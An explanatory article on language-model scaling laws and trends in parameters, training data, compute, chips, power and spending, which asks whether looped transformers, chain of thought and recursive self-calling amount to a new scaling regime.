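# Scaling trends in parameters, training data and compute, and whether recursive computation opens a new scaling regime

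## What are parameters, training data, compute and depth, and what would a new scaling regime be?

Scaling a language model means improving it by giving it more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more text to learn from, and more computation. Since about 2020, researchers have been able to predict with simple formulas how much a given increase will help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to further training after the initial run and to extra computation when the model is used.

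Recursive computation is one way to use extra arithmetic, by passing the model's output or internal state back through the same parameters, once or many times, before the final answer. People who call this a new scaling regime can mean three different things, and telling them apart takes some background.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, the model makes these predictions on existing text. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. N is the number of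 parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

Loss measures a model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Researchers average it over text the model did not train on and report it in nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, while a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the right token. Loss cannot reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable. Scaling formulas therefore include a floor, the irreducible loss, and scale reduces only the part above it.

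Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's list separately. The length of the list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the parameter count, N, as 12 × layers × width², so a model with 20 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 1 billion parameters.

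### Counting the compute

Compute is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from the layer below and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOPs per parameter.

Learning costs more. A backward pass works from the loss down through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. It has to compute two sets of quantities: how the loss responds to each parameter, and how it responds to the intermediate values in each layer, without which the calculation could not continue to the layer below. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter. The total is six for every parameter and every training token, or

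C ≈ 6ND.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives this derivation, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, uses the same factor of six.

Suppose the 1-billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion tokens, about 15 billion words. Then C is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Estimation*, a methods page by the research group Epoch AI, gives an example using a V100, an older graphics chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and assumes that training achieves 30 per cent of that peak. At that rate, a single V100 would take 37 days to train the model. Using the finished model requires only the forward pass, about 2 billion operations per token.

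The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, which grows with the length of the text. In the 20-layer example, attention adds about 4 per cent at 1,024 tokens, but at roughly 25,000 tokens it uses as much compute as everything else combined, which matters for models that reason at length. In a mixture of experts, where each token uses only some of the parameters, N has to mean the parameters in use. The formula also assumes that each parameter is used once per token, which is not true of looped models.

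### Why depth is fixed

The 20-layer model runs its 20 layers one after another for each token, whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or a long multiplication. Extra width adds work that the computer can do in parallel, so only extra layers increase the number of sequential steps.

A token cannot get around this by drawing on earlier tokens. At layer 5, it can use what earlier tokens had produced by layer 4, but not what they produced at layer 20. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that the only path from the late layers back to the early ones is through the text the model writes. They calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations between one token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion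 one, so it rises only 2.6 times while the parameters increase 27 times. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth by a similar measure has grown slowly across models with published weights.

How much this limit matters depends on the task. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers of constant depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems in one pass. With T steps of written reasoning, they can solve any problem that a logical circuit of T gates can solve. The extra steps allow repeated squaring, for example, where each step needs the result of the step before. The theorem concerns what some setting of the parameters could compute as problems grow, and does not guarantee that training will find that setting.

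On ordinary text, depth seems to matter far less. Kaplan and colleagues compared models of nearly equal size and found that one with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Extra sequential computation could therefore help a lot with multi-step problems while reducing average loss only slightly, so an experiment that measures only one may mislead about the other.

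### Three places where recursion can enter

**Within a token.** A looped transformer passes each token through a shared block of layers several times. If the middle 16 layers of the example model run four times, a token goes through 4 + 64 = 68 layer computations instead of 20. The model still has 1 billion parameters, but the forward pass takes 6.8 billion operations per token instead of 2 billion, because each parameter is counted every time it is used. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses this accounting. Training on the same 20 billion tokens would take about 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 times as much as before.

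**Across tokens.** In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, and each token becomes input for the next. A thousand tokens of reasoning give the 20-layer model up to 20,000 layer computations in sequence, for about 2 trillion operations plus attention. This is test-time compute, so 6ND does not include it. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls chain of thought horizontal and looping vertical, because a chain of thought lengthens the text, while a loop lengthens the path through the model without adding text. Some experimental hybrids feed the model's last internal state back in as the next input, so the recursion still runs from position to position but leaves no words to read.

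A model can also call itself as a program calls a subroutine. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a long prompt is stored in a programming environment outside the model. The model first receives only a description of the prompt, such as its length and opening words, and then writes code that splits the prompt into pieces, calls models on the pieces and stores the results. At recursion depth 0, the main model cannot make these calls; at depth 1, it can call an ordinary model; at depths 2 and 3, the called models can make calls of their own. Each call has its own working text. In the general scheme that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes, a call returns only its answer to the caller. Many of these calls can run in parallel, so this form of recursion can add a great deal of total compute without adding as much sequential depth.

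Recursive self-improvement is different from recursive computation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and stated in mid-2026, "We are not there yet". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it more loosely, as AI helping with AI research and thereby producing systems that help more. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that some authors say "self-improvement" even when a model only revises its own answer. A workable distinction is that looping, chain of thought and self-calling use a finished model's parameters repeatedly to produce an answer without changing them, while self-improvement produces a different model.

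### Three meanings of a new scaling regime

For a family of models that makes the best use of each compute budget, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the loss as

L(C) = E + A(C/C₀)^(−γ).

Here E is the irreducible loss, C₀ is a reference amount of compute, A is the reducible loss at that amount, and γ is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible loss falls. A new method can shift this curve, make it steeper, or introduce a quantity that the formula does not contain.

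The figures below are invented to show the difference between a shift and a steeper slope. For the ordinary model, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. The first new method has a constant compute multiplier of 2, so the ordinary model needs twice the compute to match it. The second has an exponent 15 per cent larger than the ordinary model's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, ordinary model | Reducible loss, constant multiplier of 2 | Reducible loss, steeper curve | Compute multiplier of the steeper curve |
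|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 10²² | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 8 |

At 10²⁰ FLOP the two methods give the same loss, so experiments at that budget alone could not distinguish them. At 10²⁴ FLOP, one still saves half the compute and the other saves seven eighths.

**A fixed compute multiplier** is the common case. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei calls it "shifting the curve" and says that leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. To establish one, researchers have to train the old and new methods at several compute budgets and find the same ratio at each. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for the main refinements to the transformer since 2017. Old and new versions scaled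 with nearly the same exponent, and the refinements they measured together gave a multiplier of less than 10.

**A multiplier that grows with scale** would matter more, because the method's advantage would increase with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found one in the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries an internal state from token to token, to transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. LSTMs are recurrent, so this growing advantage came from giving up a form of recursion. The largest models in the comparison had only 29 million parameters, so applying the result to modern compute budgets is an extrapolation. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had judged changes in scaling exponents negligible.

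Evidence for a growing multiplier has to meet a higher standard. If a baseline is badly tuned and falls further behind as it grows, the design compared with it will appear to have a better exponent. Chen and colleagues therefore fit a separate recipe for each design, which sets how model size, training data and training settings change as compute grows. They also test the fitted curve on a run larger than any used to fit it. The result still depends on the choice of baseline, since a multiplier can grow relative to an LSTM and stay flat relative to last year's transformer. A growing multiplier also does not always come from a new exponent. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a better split of compute between parameters and data, adopted in 2022, also helped more at larger scales, without a simple change of exponent.

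**A new quantity to scale** adds another axis to the graph. Amodei's example is reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which companies began to use in 2024 and which he describes as a new type of scaling added to the old one. To establish such a quantity, researchers have to hold parameters and training data fixed, raise the new quantity alone, and see loss or test scores improve predictably over a wide range. Rapid early gains are weak evidence, since Amodei attributes them to how little anyone had yet spent, when going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for a large jump. Even if raising the new quantity does improve a model, it may not be the best use of compute. A model might improve with every added loop but improve more if the same FLOP were used for more layers or more text.

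All three meanings carry over from loss to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a general capability score to the logarithm of training compute, and distinguishes progress that raises the line from progress that changes its slope. Its main estimates assume that all progress raises the line without changing its slope. Testing that assumption would require comparisons at very different compute budgets, which the study leaves to future work.

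## How fast have parameters, data and compute grown, and how long can that continue?

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. *Trends in AI* (2026), an Epoch AI dashboard last updated on 5 November, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year and shows the trend among the five largest models rising roughly 10,000-fold over that period. Epoch AI finds a similar pace over a longer period, with training compute across AI models of every kind growing 4.4 times a year since 2010.

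Higher spending explains most of the growth in training compute. The cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more computing power each year since 2023. Together, these would increase compute by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured rate. Companies use the money to link more chips together and run them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020.

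### The largest training runs of 2026

Laboratories now publish little about their largest models, so most figures for 2025 and 2026 are outside estimates. When a developer gives the number of parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and days, Epoch AI calculates the compute directly. Otherwise it often infers compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute Epoch AI knew, these inferred values were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inferring compute from scores does not work for reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, so Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

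Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For 2026, Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and thinks it is probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A discussion under *My picture of the present in AI* reaches such an estimate by assuming that a cluster equivalent to 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, runs for three months at 40 per cent of peak speed. Anthropic has confirmed none of these inputs, and an error in any of them would change the estimate proportionally.

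If the estimate is right, growth has slowed a little. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 60-fold in a little over three years, or between 3.5 and 4 times a year. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so its fivefold annual rate describes earlier years better than the period since.

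### From more parameters to more data

Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer can put extra compute into a larger model, more text or both. The balance between the two has changed several times. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, except in the last row, which is Nesov's estimate for a leading 2026 model. The token counts for GPT-3 and the 2026 model are calculated from the formula.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens |
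|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 530 billion | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
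| Leading model (estimate) | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 170 trillion |

Until 2021, developers competed mainly on parameters. According to Our World in Data, the parameter counts of AI models have roughly doubled every year since 2010, but the largest language models grew much faster. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Less than three years later, Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had about 350 times as many. It was three times the size of GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text.

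In 2022, DeepMind shifted the balance from parameters toward training data. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a quarter as many parameters on more than four times as much text. According to the scaling law published with Chinchilla, models should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 trained on fewer than two.

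Developers then went far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of training data to parameters, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and 15 trillion in 2024. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, data per active parameter had been growing by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Language datasets as a whole have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year.

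Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can grow without a proportional increase in the compute needed to run them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion and uses 32 billion, according to Epoch AI. Both use far fewer per token than GPT-3 did. Nesov estimates that a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones has a compute multiplier of about 3 over a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and that a ratio of 30 raises the multiplier to about 6. The optimal number of training tokens per active parameter rises by the same factors, so these models need more text.

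From GPT-3 to the estimated model of 2026, compute grew about 4,000-fold. Training tokens grew more than 500-fold, but parameters used per token grew only about sevenfold. Total parameters grew nearly 60-fold, though that figure is uncertain. The blogger alby13 (2026) reported in April that Musk had described a 10-trillion-parameter model in training, which fits the estimate of total parameters but only weakly supports it.

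Since 2024, companies have also moved compute from predicting text to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the decrease to competitive pressure and the extra time OpenAI would have needed to scale up reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments.

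Hardware alone does not set the size of the largest training run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 such runs a month, which together would use about as much compute as training Grok 4. Larger training runs have not guaranteed a lead over competitors either. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the news site Transformer. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

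### Layer counts have stayed near 100

Depth, the number of layers in a model, has not grown alongside parameters, data and compute. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) plots the layer counts of released language models using Epoch AI's data. Leading models have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier. Vegesna and Dahal, who work at the research company Q Labs, call depth "the missing scaling axis". The evidence comes mainly from models with known designs, because few developers of closed models publish their layer counts.

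Developers had reasons not to make models much deeper. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the best depth grows only with the logarithm of width, so each doubling of width calls for the same small number of extra layers. Other experiments showed advantages to depth. Among Google's T5 models, deep and narrow versions did better on practical tasks even when their loss was similar. Depth also helped more than width in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

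One explanation for the weak returns is the curse of depth. Each layer adds its output to a running total. In the usual design that total grows from layer to layer, so each new output is a smaller share of it, and the last layers contribute almost nothing. In open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, skipping layers in the second half of the model has relatively little effect on the predictions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also links the slow improvement with depth to layers that do similar work.

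Researchers disagree about whether language modelling needs no more than about 100 layers or whether the standard transformer uses its layers poorly. Vegesna and Dahal believe the design is the problem. They added a step every eight layers that brings back information from an earlier layer, and their models kept improving as depth increased to 128 layers. The models were trained on only a billion tokens. Because their width was fixed, the deeper ones also had more parameters and used more compute. The experiment shows that additional layers can still help, but not that they are the best use of the extra compute.

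### How much text is left

Training compute multiplies each year, but the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, indicating that web data grows by roughly the same amount each year.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Its 80 per cent interval for the date when language models would use all of this text ran from 2026 to 2032. The text would run out by 2027 if developers exceeded the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they exceeded it by a factor of 100.

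Newer figures suggest the early part of that range. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, and growth of 3.7 times a year from there would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2026. Nesov's estimate for a leading 2026 model implies about 170 trillion. Nesov thinks that model still had enough text, but expects a 2028 model to need 4.5 times as much as is available and a 2031 model to need 15 times as much. Laboratories do not publish these totals, so outsiders cannot check how close they are.

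The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which about four passes through a dataset worked almost as well as fresh text. Gains remained useful until about 16 passes and ended at 40. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters made too many passes through 200 million tokens and began to overfit, fitting the training text at the expense of new text, and their loss rose. The formula from the earlier experiments does not predict this, because the researchers who fitted it had removed most of the runs that overfitted. Repetition also cannot add much to the 300 trillion tokens, because Villalobos and colleagues had already raised their estimate by a factor of 2 to 5 to allow for it.

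Another response is to have models write training text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment with more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters. The best mixtures contained about 30 per cent rephrased web text, while rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports training speedups of 5 to 10 times at about that proportion. If the speedup held at every scale, it would be equivalent to multiplying compute by a large fixed factor, but experiments on small models cannot establish that. In another experiment, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the benefit of synthetic mathematics text levelled off near 300 billion tokens, only a thousandth of the estimated stock of human-written text.

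Developers could also keep the training text fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve performance by up to as much as another hundredfold increase in compute would under ideal conditions, after which the gains level off. Recursive computation is a related option because a looped model does more computation on each token without new text or more parameters. Chen and colleagues test looping on repeated data partly for this reason.

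### Chips, data centres and power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Training runs cannot keep growing four or five times a year if the supply of chips grows only 2.5 to 3 times. Leading laboratories have managed it so far partly by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together held 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started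 from 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow little faster than the world supply.

Chips were already scarce in the spring of 2026. Rental prices had risen about 30 per cent that year, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use computing capacity owned by xAI, a competitor.

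The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Under the assumptions behind the Mythos estimate, the whole site could complete a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, more than seven times the size of the Mythos run. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would raise the record for a single site about 2.5 times in 14 months. According to Epoch AI, that record had been doubling every seven months, a pace that would raise it fourfold over the same period. Companies could make up the difference with sites they have not announced, or by spreading one training run over several sites.

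Developers have less room to lengthen training runs. A long run can't take full advantage of better chips and methods that arrive after it starts, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, leading models would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times.

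Power has not stopped the expansion of compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in July 2026 that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company internally forecasts a figure in the low double digits for 2027. A site of about a gigawatt takes roughly two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 has to be under way now. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* summarises an earlier study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, which concluded that the industry could probably overcome the limits on compute, power and data through 2030.

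### Money

Epoch AI was less optimistic about finance in a May 2026 analysis. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, making them more dependent on borrowing or reserves.

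Once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending to more than double annually, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to exceed $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

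Revenue is rising fast enough to fund some of the growth in compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the company's annualised revenue at $65 billion. Compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. To sustain those rates without raising ever more outside money, both companies would need their revenue to grow about as fast, from a much larger base.

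A slowdown in spending would not halt progress, because companies would still add chips every year and chips would still improve. Nesov projects that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 but only 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, so annual growth would fall from 3.9-fold to 2.2-fold. Methods that save compute would then matter more. A method that halves the compute needed for the same result saves the equivalent of about five months of growth when compute grows fivefold a year, and more than ten months when it grows 2.2-fold.

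## What do the scaling laws for parameters and data predict?

A developer can usually afford only one training run at the largest size. Researchers therefore train many small models, fit a formula to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a larger model. The formulas in use today come from two papers, published in 2020 and 2022, which gave conflicting advice on how to use extra compute.

### Kaplan's advice: grow the model first

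Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only the number of parameters held a model back, its loss followed

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076.

When only the amount of text held it back, the loss followed

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095.

N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly as parameters and data increase. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5 per cent (2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95), and doubling the text reduces it by 6 per cent.

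Larger models also learned more from each token, so Kaplan and colleagues advised using most additional compute to make models larger. They estimated that the best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens D as C^0.27. With a thousand times more compute, a developer would build a model about 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times as much text.

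The same experiments included a recurrent transformer, an earlier design similar to today's looped models. It did slightly better than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, but it used more compute per parameter.

### Chinchilla's advice: grow both together

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, they varied model size at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too few tokens. This optimal size grew with compute, C, as C^0.49. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should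 grow at about the same rate. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test this, outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger.

One of the methods fitted a formula to all the final losses at once:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

E is the irreducible loss. A·N^(−α) is the error that remains because the model has only N parameters, however long it trains. B·D^(−β) is the error that remains because training stops after D tokens. A and B set the size of the two errors, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

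Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482·N^(−0.348) + 2,085·D^(−0.366).

### Splitting a compute budget

Suppose a developer has C operations to spend, so that 6ND = C. Then D = C/6N, and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

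A larger N shrinks the second term but enlarges the third, because a bigger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when

αA·N^(−α) = βB·D^(−β).

At that point, 1 per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1 per cent more text. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

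If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, and parameters and text grow together.

Putting N* and D* back into the formula turns both error terms into multiples of the same power of C. The best loss at each budget is therefore

L* = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β),

where K collects the constants. This curve is the compute-optimal frontier. Its exponent is about half of α or β, because compute has to pay for parameters and text at once. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, γ is 0.178.

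The table applies their formula to four budgets, starting with the 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP that would train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.94 billion | 21 billion | 0.71 | 2.53 |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.1 billion | 66 billion | 0.47 | 2.29 |
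| 1.2 × 10²² | 9.9 billion | 201 billion | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 619 billion | 0.21 | 2.03 |

Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, which removes about a third of it. The first tenfold rise lowers the total loss by 0.24 nats, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.11. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

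### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's setup and corrected one thing at a time. On one dataset, their first runs had the best N growing as C^0.84, close to the 0.88 in Kaplan's uncorrected data. Counting the arithmetic in the model's final layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because the original warm-up took up most or all of the smallest models' useful training time. Matching the learning rate's decay to the length of each run, which addressed the suspected cause, lowered it only slightly,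 to 0.57. Choosing the batch size and optimiser settings separately for each model brought the exponent to 0.50, even without learning-rate decay.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace much of the gap to what Kaplan counted as a parameter. Kaplan excluded the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's law at Kaplan's model sizes and without embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Kaplan's formula for loss and compute also left out irreducible loss, so it fitted a slow fall towards zero to a curve that levels off above zero. That helps explain why its exponent was 0.057 instead of 0.178.

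Each of these choices affected small models more than large ones, so together they changed the slope, even though none looks important in a single run. A comparison of looped and ordinary models can go wrong in the same way.

### How far to trust Chinchilla's law

Besiroglu and colleagues found two problems with the original Chinchilla fit. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its exponents enough to distort predictions. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with the original paper's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they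 used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this ratio as a calibration from real training runs, because it does not follow cleanly from the fitted constants.

The form of the equation is less secure. Adding the two error terms implies that extra text removes the same amount of loss from a small model as from a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured the losses of hundreds of models and found that parameters and text help more together than the sum allows. They raise the sum to a fitted power:

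L = (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^k + E.

Setting k to 1 gives Chinchilla's law. Adding k reduced the average prediction error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent for three runs well beyond the range of the paper's own training grid. On an older dataset, it only reduced the error at that distance from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. The algebra for splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens stays the same, but the fitted constants change, and at the largest budgets the two laws' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100.

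*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also reports that the standard formula fits Chinchilla's data relatively poorly, and that flexible statistical methods fit better but give a similar compute-optimal frontier. The frontier is therefore more reliable than the formula's predictions for models far from the best ratio of parameters to data, such as small models trained on huge amounts of text.

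### Repeated text

Hoffmann and colleagues never showed a model the same text twice, so their law has no term for repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues added one in 2023, in a law that Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list among many extensions of the Chinchilla formula. It replaces D with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth about 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 are worth about 10.5U, and 40 are worth about 15U, with a limit of 16U for any number of passes. The law similarly reduces the value of parameters beyond the number suited to the unique text, but more steeply, so a developer short of text should add passes faster than parameters.

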